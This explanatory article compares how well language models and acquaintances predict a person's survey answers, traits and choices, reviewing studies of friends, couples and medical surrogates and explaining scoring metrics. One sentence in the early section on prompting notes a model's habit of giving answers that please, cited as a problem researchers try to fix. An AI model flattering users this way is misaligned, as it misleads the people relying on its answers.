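# Can language models predict a person's stated opinions better than friends and partners can?

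## What is being predicted and how a comparison is set up

Psychologists have long tested how well people know each other by asking friends, partners and relatives to describe someone, then checking the description against that person's own answers. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now attempt the same task, and a small body of research compares how well models and people do it.

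In a simple version of the test, a woman answers 50 opinion questions on subjects such as immigration, taxes and same-sex marriage. Her partner answers the same questions as he thinks she would, and a language model does the same using some information about her. A researcher then counts how many of her answers each predicted correctly.

The woman is the target, the person whose answers the others try to predict. Each question is an item. Her partner is an acquaintance, which here means anyone who knows the target personally. The rest of the design consists of the information each predictor has, the instructions each one receives, and the score.

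The partner and the model almost never start from the same information. The partner has years of shared life to draw on, most of which nobody could write down. The model has general knowledge of people from its training, plus whatever facts about the target the researcher supplies, which could be her age and party or a long interview. A win for either side therefore reflects both how it reasons and what information it had. To compare the reasoning alone, a researcher would have to give a human stranger the same facts about the target that the model gets. Those facts must also leave out the answers to the test items. For this reason, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, withheld 183 questions when they built models of 500 participants in a long-running German panel survey.

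Researchers can ask an acquaintance to predict the target's answers ("Answer as she would") or to give their own view of her ("What is she like?"). A candid friend may rate her as less patient than she rates herself, while knowing well what she would put down. Personality studies often collect the second kind of rating, so a friend's disagreement with the target in those studies is not always a failed prediction. Researchers can similarly tell a model to play the part of the target or to predict the target's answers as an outside expert would. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests the expert approach as a remedy for a model's habit of giving answers that please.

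The simplest score is the share of items on which the predictor's answers match the target's. This score favors predictors who know the popular answers, because they can match the target on many items by using item means (the average answers other people give) without detecting any individual signal (the part of the target's answers that departs from those averages).

### Prompts and fine-tuning

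A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. The prompt is the text a user gives it to continue. If the prompt ends with a survey question, the most likely continuation is an answer, and the earlier text affects which answer is most likely. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) describes the usual method, in which researchers write a person's age, race, gender, party, income and education into the prompt and have the model answer as that person. Other researchers include far more. In a project summarised by Kinzinger and Hartmann, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and pasted each person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words, into the prompt.

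In fine-tuning, the researcher instead continues the model's training on new examples. This changes the numbers inside the model, so what it learned stays in place whatever the next prompt contains. The examples could all come from one person, but in the larger projects they come from many people. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. This training can make a model better at predicting survey respondents in general, but the researcher still has to supply information about the particular person whose opinions are being predicted.

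Kim and Lee's method falls between the two. They left the language model unchanged and used it only to turn the text of each question into a list of 50 numbers. A second list of 50 numbers represents the respondent, and a third list represents the survey year. A small network, trained on answers to the General Social Survey (a US survey of opinions and attitudes that began in 1972), adjusts the respondent's list to fit their answers to other questions, then combines all the lists into a probability that the respondent agrees with a new statement. The personal data is therefore in the respondent's list rather than in a prompt or the language model. A report that "a fine-tuned model predicted people's opinions" could refer to any of these arrangements, which differ considerably in how much information about one individual the system uses.

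### Opinions, traits, preferences and behaviour

Reports on this research often run together four things that a predictor might be trying to get right.

- A stated opinion is the answer the target gives when someone asks for a view. Kim and Lee's example of an item is "Do you agree with legalizing same-sex marriage?"
- A self-rated personality trait is the target's description of her own character. A typical item would be "I keep my things in order", which she marks from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).
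- A preference or choice is a selection among options. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), Americans read pairs of life stories, which differed in matters such as income, length of life and working conditions, and picked the life they would rather have.
- Behaviour is what the target does. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) concerns one such outcome, whether people in rural Ghana and in Sweden got vaccinated against COVID-19.

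The four categories overlap somewhat. For example, a choice between two policy proposals takes the form of a preference, but its content is close to an opinion. The categories still differ in what makes a prediction correct and what evidence a predictor can use.

A prediction of a stated opinion is correct if it matches the target's answer. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) warns that the stances users put on record may not always reflect their true beliefs. That is a good reason to be cautious about what a correct prediction means, but the prediction is still correct because the task was to predict the recorded answer. The target's own answer is less decisive for a trait rating, which describes conduct that other people can see. A flatmate has direct evidence about whether the target keeps her things in order, and may have better evidence than she does, but may never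 have heard her mention interest rates.

The reverse is plausibly true of a model. People often write about same-sex marriage, and their views on it tend to correlate with religion, age and party, so a few facts about a person may help a model a lot in predicting that answer. Far less has been written about the state of one woman's desk. Behaviour also depends on circumstances that attitude questionnaires don't record. Somebody who correctly predicts that she favours vaccination may still be wrong about whether she had the injection, because that can depend on how far away the clinic is or whether she could get the morning off work.

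There is some evidence that accuracy varies in this way. Kinzinger and Hartmann report the results of Park's interview-based models as normalised accuracy, which is the model's agreement with the target divided by the target's own consistency on the same items two weeks later. The figure was 0.83 on the General Social Survey, 0.80 on a questionnaire about the Big Five (five broad personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness) and 0.66 on economic games, in which participants make decisions about money. The answer formats differ, so the gaps are rough, but the same kind of model, using the same kind of interview, did clearly worse on the games than on the survey. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* (2026) reports that result from a test on people's real reactions to social media posts.

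### One person or an average

A larger source of confusion is the difference between predicting a person and predicting a group, because the method that is more accurate about a group can be less accurate about the people in it. Suppose 60 out of 100 people agree with a statement. A method that predicts agreement for 60 people chosen at random gets the group total exactly right, but on average it is correct for only 52 of the 100 individuals. A method that predicts everyone will agree overestimates the total by 40 but is correct for 60 individuals.

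In a survey experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups, show one group a message, show the other a different message or none, and ask everyone the same question. The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers. A model could overstate support by 20 points in both groups and still predict the treatment effect exactly, because the errors cancel when the averages are subtracted.

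Headlines about AI predicting human responses often report results of this last kind. The best-known example is a study that Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues published in Nature in 2026. As the economist Steve Bickley describes it, they collected 70 experiments that other researchers had run in the United States, with almost 120,000 participants. They gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, descriptions of hypothetical respondents and the messages and questions from each experiment, and asked it to estimate how those respondents would answer. They calculated the treatment effects in the simulated answers and compared them with the real ones.

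Predicted effects closely matched actual ones. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) report a correlation of 0.81 across the 156 comparisons between conditions about which the original experimenters had a hypothesis. A higher figure that also circulates, 0.85, comes from the study's working-paper version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, which covered a slightly different set of 476 effects and 105,165 participants.

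A correlation measures whether the predicted effects are large where the real ones are large, but ignores their absolute size. Bickley notes that GPT-4's predicted effects were around twice as big as the real ones. Shao and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a predictor that always answers "no effect". GPT-4's squared error was only 10 per cent lower, but 66 per cent lower once they had scaled its predictions down. GPT-4's predictions therefore contained real information about which messages work, but their raw sizes were a poor guide to how well those messages work.

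These results don't directly show whether GPT-4 could fill in one woman's form, because the respondents in the prompts were hypothetical and the study's main test compared predicted and actual average effects rather than individual answers. Popular accounts blur this distinction. Stanford University (2025) described the project as a way to determine how well AI "predicts human behavior", although it examined survey answers and averages. Anthis and colleagues list it among the most compelling results in the field, alongside Park's interview study, which did predict individuals' answers.

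It is safest to score each level of prediction separately, as *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* does for vaccination. Its measures include the accuracy of predictions for individuals, the vaccination rate in each group and the effect of the campaign. Models not trained on quantitative data missed the rates by up to 75 percentage points. Models trained on such data could reproduce the outcomes without capturing how the campaign changed them.

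Researchers call a language model that stands in for one real person a digital twin. Kinzinger and Hartmann define it as a model built from one individual's real responses that has to answer new questions as that individual would. They contrast it with a simulated respondent that is given only a handful of demographic facts and so represents a segment of the population. A researcher can combine many twins to get a picture of a group, but cannot recover actual people from a simulated typical 40-year-old Republican.

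However, a model called a twin may have a lot of information about the target and still give the answers that anyone of her age and party would give. In a test on personality questionnaires, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models stayed close to the population's typical scores, and concluded that a low average error is not in itself evidence that a twin reflects the individual. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports a new study in which twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they were modeled on.

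A comparison from Brazil offers one way to test whether a model uses more than a person's group label. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) covers people's choices between pairs of policy proposals from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, the rival presidential candidates. A simple rule, that left-wing people prefer Lula's proposals and right-wing people prefer Bolsonaro's, already predicts many choices. But the rule makes no prediction when both proposals come from the same programme, so on those pairs a model has to draw on more than the person's political camp.

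### Which direct comparisons exist

Direct comparisons, in which a model and an acquaintance both make predictions about the same person, are much rarer than tests of a model alone, and most concern personality. For 68 people, *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) compares a model's inferences with Facebook friends' answers to a ten-item personality questionnaire about them. In an informal trial for Every's *Does GPT-4 Know Me Better Than My Girlfriend?* (2023), the writer, who was the only subject, took a personality test and then had GPT-4 and his girlfriend each predict his answers. The University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind* describes a study that compares a model with people close to the subject and extends the comparison to everyday behaviours and daily emotions.

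Other studies concern medical treatment choices, where the human predictor is a surrogate, someone who knows the patient and decides or predicts for them. Some studies compare a model with a person who does not know the target. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, for example, uses another respondent's choice as the benchmark, so it cannot show how a model would compare with a friend. Few studies directly compare models with friends or partners on stated opinions, as in the example of the woman and her 50 questions, and those that do are small.

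## How accurately friends, partners and relatives predict a person's answers

Judging a model's score requires knowing how well people who know the target would do. Researchers have measured this for political attitudes, everyday tastes, medical treatment choices and personality traits. In all four areas, acquaintances generally do better than random guessing. Their lead is much smaller over simple methods such as assuming the target agrees with them or picking the most popular answer. In one experiment, older couples did worse than they would have by picking the most popular answer.

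### How an acquaintance reaches a guess

Suppose a man has to guess whether his partner would pay higher taxes to fund universal health care. His best evidence is something she has said. If she once complained about her sister's hospital bill and said everyone should be covered, he has a good idea of her answer. But few couples have discussed every item on a long questionnaire, and she may have changed her mind since, or said it to avoid an argument.

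When people can't remember anything that suggests how a friend or partner would answer, they can assume that she shares their own opinion, which psychologists call projection. They can also guess from what people like her tend to think. For example, if she is a 34-year-old nurse who votes for the Democrats, they might reason that she probably favours public health care because most such people do. Researchers call this stereotyping, by which they don't mean prejudice.

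He probably mixes these methods, starting from his own view and moving away from it when he can think of a reason why hers would differ. The mixture matters because projection fails on items where the two of them disagree, while stereotyping fails on items where she is unusual for her group. He can get those items right only by luck or by knowing something about her in particular.

### Political attitudes among friends

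The most detailed evidence on stated opinions comes from *Real and Perceived Attitude Agreement in Social Networks* (Goel, Mason and Watts, 2010). The researchers built a Facebook application that 2,504 people installed in early 2008, during the US presidential campaign. Users answered yes-or-no questions about their own views and guessed how particular friends would answer. The 47 political questions, adapted from the General Social Survey, covered moral questions, civil rights, foreign affairs and the economy, as well as party and political engagement. The researchers analysed 12,163 cases, involving 900 people, in which both friends had answered a question and one had guessed the other's answer.

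Friends gave the same answer 75 per cent of the time but thought they did 80 per cent of the time. Two people picked at random from the sample agreed 63 per cent of the time. That figure is high partly because 77 per cent of users leaned towards the Democrats, which also makes guessing easier. The researchers therefore used a regression model to estimate the results for a question that split the sample evenly.

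| Pair of friends | Actually agree | Think they agree | Guess correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mutual friends, do not discuss politics | 62% | 75% | 68% |
| Typical pair | 67% | 78% | 74% |
| 20 mutual friends, discuss politics | 73% | 80% | 79% |

In a typical pair, the guesser was right 74 per cent of the time, but was much more accurate when the two friends agreed than when they disagreed. On 100 evenly divisive questions, the friends would agree on about 67, and the guesser would get 90 per cent of those right, or about 60. They would disagree on the other 33, and the guesser would notice only 41 per cent of these disagreements, or about 14. Somebody who assumed agreement every time would score 67, so whatever else friends knew about each other added about seven correct answers per 100 questions.

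The closest pairs guessed 11 points better than the most distant pairs, but they also agreed 11 points more often. Both groups therefore did only about six points better than someone who always assumes agreement. Even the close friends who said they discussed politics noticed only 46 per cent of their disagreements.

People predicted 77 per cent of answers correctly for friends with whom they discussed politics, compared with 71 per cent for other friends, although friends who talk about politics may simply know each other better. The application also asked frivolous questions, such as whether a friend would rather read minds or fly. Accuracy on these was lower, at 66 per cent, but people noticed 41 per cent of disagreements, the same share as on political questions.

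To find out how users guessed their friends' views, Goel and colleagues compared people with popular and unpopular views. Both groups would predict agreement equally often if everyone assumed their friends thought as they did, whereas people with unpopular views would expect much less agreement if everyone relied on stereotypes. The results fell in between. People whose view was shared by 40 per cent of the sample agreed with 58 per cent of their friends but thought they agreed with 70 per cent. For people whose view was shared by 60 per cent, the figures were 75 and 84 per cent. Those with unpopular views made too little allowance for being unusual, and they guessed less accurately (70 per cent against 78).

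Users who guessed that a friend agreed with them on one issue were only slightly more likely to guess that the friend agreed with them on others (the correlation was 0.08). This is little sign that they based their guesses on a general impression of whether the friend agreed with them.

Users could skip a question if they didn't know the friend well enough, which probably raised the accuracy of their guesses. The sample was young and liberal, and a Facebook friend can be anyone from a spouse to a former classmate. The study gives no separate accuracy for spouses, though some users were disconcerted to find that they didn't know what their husband or wife thought about an issue. Goel and colleagues compare their 74 per cent with 91 per cent for political attitudes in a 2009 study of college freshmen and 51 per cent for political affiliation in a 1969 study of urban men.

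### Why projection often works

When two people are alike, projection, or assuming that the other person shares one's own attitudes, can be the best way for them to predict each other's answers. In *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, Hoch (1987) asked participants to predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their average graduate school peer, or their own spouse. He then calculated how much weight each participant should have given their own attitudes.

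Among participants predicting consumers, 63 per cent relied too much on their own attitudes, compared with 24 per cent of those predicting a spouse and 16 per cent of those predicting peers. Across the whole study, 65 per cent of participants would have been more accurate if they had relied on their own attitudes more. They seemed to have trouble identifying other useful information about the people they were predicting and using it consistently.

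For example, suppose a couple would give the same answer to 75 of 100 yes-or-no questions. If the man projects, predicting his own answer every time, he scores 75. Now suppose he tries harder and predicts that she will differ from him on 20 questions. If she differs on eight of those, he gets eight right, where projection would have given him 12. He still projects on the other 80 questions and gets 63 right. His total falls to 71, even though he now recognises eight disagreements he would otherwise have missed.

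Predicting disagreement improves a friend's accuracy only if he is right more than half the time when he does it. The estimates for a typical pair imply that the friends on Facebook predicted disagreement on about 21 questions in 100 and were right on about 14 of them, so they got about seven more questions right than if they had always predicted their own answers.

Projection makes predictions less accurate when two people are unlike. If the man had to predict the answers of a stranger who shared only 45 of his 100 answers, he would get 45 right by projecting, compared with about 50 by tossing a coin. He therefore needs some idea of how alike he and the other person are before he can decide how much to project.

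Partners seem to project more when they have more in common. In *Projection in person perception among spouses*, Schul and Vinokur (2000) studied 627 cohabiting couples and found substantial projection in people's reports of their partners' depressive symptoms. In a subsample of 227 couples, they also examined other moods, attitudes and behaviours, and found that projection rose with the similarity of the partners' shared experiences. This would be sensible if similar experiences led to similar answers, but two people can form different opinions of the same events.

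Projection also complicates comparisons with a model. A partner may score well largely because the couple are alike, and a model can't use that similarity unless the researcher gives it the partner's answers. A researcher can look separately at the items on which the couple disagree to learn how much the partner knows about the target.

### Couples and each other's tastes

*Older but not wiser* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd, 2010) tested whether couples who have been together longer are better at predicting each other's preferences, as opposed to opinions. The 38 younger couples had been together for about two years on average, and the 20 older couples for almost 41. Each person rated 40 dishes, 40 films and 38 kitchen designs on a four-point scale, then predicted their partner's ratings. The researchers chose fairly obscure items, such as a Camembert omelette with chanterelles, so that participants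 could not rely on remembering what their partner had said about those items.

A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the partner's rating exactly, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. The younger couples scored 42.2 per cent and the older couples 36.5 per cent. Both groups thought they had done far better. On average, participants estimated that 61.7 per cent of their predictions were correct.

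Always choosing the most popular rating in the target's age group would have scored 40.6 per cent for the younger targets and 44.1 per cent for the older ones. The younger couples scored less than two percentage points above this rule, and the older couples scored nearly eight points below it. The comparison is slightly unfair to the couples, because the researchers calculated the most popular ratings from the participants' own answers, while real people have to guess what is popular and aren't especially good at it. When participants later guessed what an average person of their partner's age and sex would like, the younger ones identified the most popular rating for only 33.4 per cent of items and the older ones for 44.4 per cent.

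The targets themselves were not very consistent either. When 100 of the participants rated everything again six to eight weeks later, they gave the same rating to only 53.1 per cent of items, which makes the partners' overall accuracy of about 40 per cent look less poor. Partners had correctly predicted 45.5 per cent of the ratings that stayed the same and 34 per cent of those that changed.

The gap between the age groups came from items on which the partners' tastes differed. Where their tastes matched, both groups predicted about 57 per cent of ratings correctly. Where they differed, the younger couples predicted 33.9 per cent correctly and the older couples 26.1 per cent, barely above chance. Older participants also more often predicted that their partner would give the same rating as they did (50.9 per cent of the time against 44.4), although older partners were no more alike than younger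 ones. Scheibehenne and colleagues suggest that the older participants assumed too much similarity, perhaps because they believed they already knew each other well and had stopped paying attention.

That explanation is plausible, but the study can't establish it because the researchers compared different couples at one point in time instead of following the same couples for 40 years. The older generation may have predicted less accurately from the start, or age may have affected their memory, sight and hearing. The safer conclusion is that long acquaintance does not guarantee accuracy. Earlier research on student couples, which Scheibehenne and colleagues cite, also found no gain in accuracy from longer relationships, though all of those relationships were fairly short.

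In their review of older work, accuracy varied a lot with the topic and who was being predicted. In Hoch's study, predictions correlated at 0.51 with a spouse's actual answers but only 0.08 with those of the average consumer (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In another study about activities such as going to a bar or cleaning a room, the correlation was 0.57 for couples and 0.44 for college roommates. For spouses predicting each other's reactions to new product ideas, it was 0.27.

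### Relatives and medical treatment choices

When a patient can no longer make decisions, doctors may ask a surrogate, sometimes a relative, to choose the treatment the patient would have chosen. The patient usually can't confirm whether the surrogate was right. Researchers therefore describe hypothetical situations to people who can still decide for themselves, and compare their choices with their surrogates' predictions. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, describe this as an established approach and recommend it for testing computer predictions too.

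Surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment choices 68 per cent of the time in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a systematic review of 16 studies (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006). This often-cited figure is based on 19,526 paired answers from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who responded to 151 hypothetical scenarios. Guessing at random between accepting and refusing a treatment would be right half the time.

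Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than others, and neither were those who had discussed treatment preferences with the patient. The second result is surprising, because one would expect surrogates to remember what the patient said and use it. Perhaps a general remark, such as not wanting to be "kept alive by machines", does little to help a surrogate predict whether the patient would accept a ventilator for a week with a good chance of recovery.

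A coin toss is also a weak baseline, because people often agree about treatment. If 80 out of 100 patients would accept antibiotics for a treatable infection, a surrogate who always predicted acceptance would be right 80 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the individual patients. In a scenario that divided patients evenly, the same rule would be right half the time. An average accuracy of 68 per cent over many scenarios therefore does not measure how much surrogates know about their own relatives.

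The review also measured how well surrogates predicted patients' answers about imagined illnesses, and people may choose differently when they are actually ill. Even so, two decades later, Earp and colleagues still describe surrogates as often inaccurate, and add that many find the task very stressful.

### Personality ratings

Personality researchers usually report self-other agreement, the correlation between people's ratings of themselves and an acquaintance's ratings of them. Because the acquaintance normally gives their own view of the person, the correlation is only a rough guide to how well the acquaintance would predict that person's answers.

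In a large meta-analysis covering all of the Big Five personality traits, other people's ratings of a person agreed most closely with the person's own on extraversion, with conscientiousness just behind, and least on agreeableness. A single friend's ratings correlated with the person's own at 0.40 for extraversion and 0.29 for agreeableness. The correlations were higher for family members (0.48 and 0.37) and lower for work colleagues (0.24 and 0.23) and for strangers who may have seen only a photograph or a short video (0.22 and 0.09).

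Some newer results are considerably higher. In *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample*, Zola, Condon and Revelle (2021) collected 1,554 reports from acquaintances on 921 people who had taken an online personality survey. The acquaintances' ratings correlated with people's own at between 0.63 and 0.72 for four of the Big Five traits and at 0.42 for openness. Participation was voluntary, and people willing to have others describe them may be unusually easy to describe or have friends who know them unusually well. A model that reaches a correlation of 0.5 would be more accurate than the average friend in the older studies, but less accurate than these acquaintances on every trait except openness.

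*Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis of 152 samples with 33,033 participants, found almost no difference between the average ratings people gave themselves and those their acquaintances gave them. This suggests that self-flattery is not the main reason the two sets of ratings disagree. People and their acquaintances differ over who is more outgoing or more anxious than others.

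### What an acquaintance has had the chance to learn

Other people predict a person's answers best when those answers show in daily behavior. Strangers' ratings of extraversion correlate at 0.22 with self-ratings, because talkative people are easy to spot. For emotional stability, the correlation is 0.08 for strangers, 0.14 for work colleagues, 0.33 for friends and 0.43 for family. Colleagues may see the person every weekday, but people often hide their worries at work. Being confided in seems to matter more for judging emotional stability than meeting often.

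Tastes follow a similar pattern. The couples in the taste study correctly predicted 45.8 per cent of their partners' ratings for food, which they dealt with every day, 41.5 per cent for films and 33.1 per cent for kitchen designs. They also predicted strong likes and dislikes better than mild ones (43.8 per cent against 37.7), probably because people are more likely to mention a dish they hate than one they find slightly dull.

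Political opinions are harder to observe, and people choose whom to tell. In *It could turn ugly*, Cowan and Baldassarri (2018) found that people in a large and diverse sample of American adults hide their political views from those they disagree with. A friend therefore hears very little disagreement and may reasonably conclude that the two of them think alike. This could help explain why the Facebook users noticed so few disagreements. Goel and colleagues favour a simpler but compatible explanation, that friends who talk about politics rarely go into enough detail to learn each other's positions on particular issues.

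What a friend knows about someone may also depend on the kind of conversations they have had. In *How do we get to know someone?*, Brockbank, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2025) first had 185 people rate 235 questions on nine scales, such as how personal each question was and how much it would help in getting to know someone. The raters largely agreed, and a single dimension running from small talk to deep questions accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in the average ratings.

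The researchers then asked 188 other people to write answers to three deep questions and three small-talk questions. They also rated themselves from 0 to 100 on 60 items, mostly about personality, with a few on matters such as political and religious affiliation. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read the written answers and predicted the self-ratings. To check whether the predictions reflected more than typical answers, the researchers repeatedly compared them with the ratings of randomly chosen other participants. The average squared error rose from 783 to about 1,038, so the written answers contained information about the individuals who wrote them.

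Predictions were slightly more accurate when based on answers to deep questions than on small talk. The average squared error was 820 with the deep answers and 878 with the small talk, or a typical error of about 28.6 points against 29.6 on the 100-point scale. Brockbank and colleagues suggest that the procedure may have narrowed the gap, because participants had to spend at least two minutes on each answer. One person, writing about a favourite pair of shoes, was more personal than most people are in small talk, explaining that suede ankle boots made them feel like a poet.

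The experiment measured how much a language model could infer from the answers, and friends may infer more or less. It also mostly concerned self-rated traits. A friend who hears that someone struggles to rest may infer that they are anxious or conscientious but still have no idea what they think about immigration.

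## How predictions are scored

Studies of prediction report hit rates, average errors and several kinds of correlation, and these measures can rank the same two predictors differently. In an invented example, a woman answers five opinion items on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and a friend and a model each predict her answers. The model always predicts the mean answer for each item.

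| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's answer | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Item mean (and model's prediction) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Friend's prediction | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

### Hits and distances

The exact hit rate is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of items. The model is right on items 3 and 5 and the friend on items 1 and 4, so both score 40 per cent. This measure treats all misses alike, so the friend's guess on item 5, which is two points out, counts the same as the model's guess on item 1, which is one point out. That makes sense when the options have no order, as with a list of political parties, but on a scale of agreement it ignores how close each guess was.

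Mean absolute error uses the distances. If t is the target's answer to an item, p the prediction and n the number of items, then

mean absolute error = (|p₁ − t₁| + |p₂ − t₂| + … + |pₙ − tₙ|) ÷ n

The model's errors are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0, which average 0.6. The friend's are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 2, which average 0.8, so the model is more accurate. Some researchers square each error before averaging, which penalises large misses more heavily. Squaring leaves the model's score at 0.6 but raises the friend's to 1.2.

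An unsure predictor's best guess also depends on the measure. Suppose a friend thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the target will answer 1, a 30 per cent chance of 4 and a 30 per cent chance of 5. The best guess for the hit rate is 1, the most likely answer. For mean absolute error it is 4, the median, and for squared error it is 3.1, the average, even though the friend doesn't expect the target to answer 3. Someone told only to "answer as she would" can't know which measure the researcher will use, and will probably give the most likely answer. A model that stays near the middle of the scale will tend to look better on squared error than on hit rate.

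### Correlation across items and across people

For one person, the formula for the correlation between predictions and answers is

r = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(pᵢ − p̄) ÷ √[Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

where Σ means "add up over the items", t̄ is the target's average answer and p̄ is the average prediction. The woman's average is 3, so her answers lie 2, −1, 1, −2 and 0 points from it. The model's predictions lie 0.8, −0.2, 0.8, −1.2 and −0.2 points from their own average of 3.2. Putting these into the formula gives 5 ÷ √(10 × 2.8), or about 0.94. For the friend it gives 12 ÷ √(10 × 19.2), or about 0.87. The model wins again.

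This correlation is unaffected by the general level of the predictions, so a friend's score would not drop if they guessed one point too high on every item. The score depends mainly on knowing which statements attract more agreement than others. Most people know that to some extent, and the item means capture it almost perfectly.

The result also depends on how the researcher worded the items. If item 4 had said the opposite, every 1 would have become a 5 and every 2 a 4. The hits and errors would have stayed the same, but the model would have lost its lead, because it and the friend would both have correlated with the target at 0.91.

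Researchers can instead calculate the correlation across people for a single item or trait. The formula is the same, but each pair of numbers comes from a different target instead of a different item. This correlation measures how well a predictor tells people apart. If a predictor gives every target the item mean, its predictions don't vary, so the correlation is undefined.

Self-other agreement is a correlation across people. The 0.40 for friends' ratings of extraversion, for example, measures how well those ratings distinguish more outgoing people from less outgoing ones. It isn't comparable to a model's correlation across one person's items, which is usually much higher. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports both kinds of correlation for the same predictions. On 17 judgement and decision tasks, digital twins built with several models matched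 between 68 and 72 per cent of people's answers. Their correlations across items were medium to large, but most of their correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks those correlations were no better than random predictions could produce.

The difference can be large for personality too. In the revised version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, the interview study by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), the same predictions of Big Five scores correlated with people's own scores at 0.83 across the five traits within each person, but at 0.56 across people on each trait. For the economic games, the two figures were 0.48 and 0.11. Park and colleagues explain that the higher figure for the games largely reflects knowing which games lead people to hand over more money.

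### Removing the item means

To find out what a predictor knows about a particular person, a researcher can subtract each item's mean from both the person's answer and the prediction. The woman's answers differ from the item means by 1, −1, 0, −1 and 0, and these differences are her individual signal. The friend's predictions differ from the means by 1, −2, 1, −1 and −2, while the model's predictions all equal the means.

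The friend's deviations correlate with the woman's at about 0.67 (3.4 ÷ √(2.8 × 9.2)). The model has no deviations left to correlate. On the same five answers, the two predictors tie on hits, the model does better on mean absolute error and correlation across items, and the friend does better on individual signal.

The friend's error is larger than the model's because she exaggerates. She got the direction right on all three items where the woman is unusual, but she overshot on item 2 and expected differences on items 3 and 5 that didn't exist. If a researcher halved all the friend's deviations, her predictions would become 4.5, 2, 4.5, 1.5 and 2, and her mean absolute error would fall to 0.5, which is lower than the model's. Her answers therefore contain useful information about the woman that the model lacks. However, someone who wanted the smallest error and couldn't adjust the friend's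 guesses should still choose the model.

Five items are far too few to rule out luck. With many people and items, researchers can pool all the deviations. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, call the squared correlation between predicted and actual deviations the "de-meaned R²":

de-meaned R² = [correlation of (t − m) with (p − m)]²

where m is the item mean and the correlation runs over every combination of person and item. Squaring makes the figures look small. A correlation of 0.67 becomes 0.45, and one of 0.2 becomes 0.04.

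Even a small de-meaned R² can reflect more than chance. When Ahn and colleagues shuffled a GPT-4.1 model's predictions for a set of behavioural studies among the participants 10,000 times, the de-meaned R² fell from 4.4 per cent to no more than 0.04 per cent. The original predictions therefore contained a little information about the individual participants.

### Scores for stated probabilities

A predictor can also state a probability, such as an 80 per cent chance that the target agrees. For a yes-or-no item, the Brier score is

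Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the probability given to "yes", and o is 1 if the target says yes and 0 if she says no. Researchers average it over items, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if she says yes and 0.64 if she says no, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. When an item has more than two options, researchers usually add up the squared differences for all of them.

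Log loss looks only at the probability q that the predictor gave to the answer the target chose:

log loss = −ln(q)

Log loss is 0.22 if the predictor gave the person's actual answer a probability of 0.8, 1.61 if it gave 0.2 and 4.61 if it gave 0.01. The loss is infinite if the predictor gave that answer a probability of 0. Log loss therefore penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does.

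Both scores reward predictors for stating what they believe. If a predictor believes the chance of "yes" is b but states p, it should expect a Brier score of b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p². This simplifies to (p − b)² + b(1 − b), which is smallest when p equals b. If predictions were scored by absolute distance instead, a predictor that was 60 per cent sure of "yes" would get the lowest expected error by claiming to be certain.

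These scores are hard to apply to friends, who normally give one answer and no probability. If a researcher treated that answer as 100 per cent certain, a single mistake would give the friend an infinite log loss. The researcher should either ask the friend how sure she is or score only the model's most likely answer. Asking for confidence may put friends at a disadvantage if they are as overconfident as the couples in the study of tastes.

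A Brier score is hard to interpret alone, because some items are more predictable than others. Researchers can convert it into a skill score by dividing it by the Brier score of a baseline and subtracting the result from 1. The baseline might give each option a probability equal to the share of other people who chose it. A skill score of 0 means the predictor did only as well as the baseline, and a negative score means it did worse.

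### Self-consistency and normalised accuracy

People don't always give the same answer twice. If the woman answers 100 items today and again in two weeks, she might repeat 80 of her answers. Nobody could reasonably be expected to foresee every change, so some researchers judge a predictor against her 80 per cent instead of 100:

normalised accuracy = agreement with the target ÷ the target's self-consistency

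If a person repeats 80 per cent of her answers when asked again, a model that matches 68 per cent of her answers has a normalised accuracy of 68 ÷ 80, or 85 per cent. This means the model predicts her answers 85 per cent as well as she repeats them. Park and colleagues calculated their well-known figure of 85 per cent this way, from a raw accuracy of 68.85 per cent on the General Social Survey and a self-consistency of 81.25 per cent.

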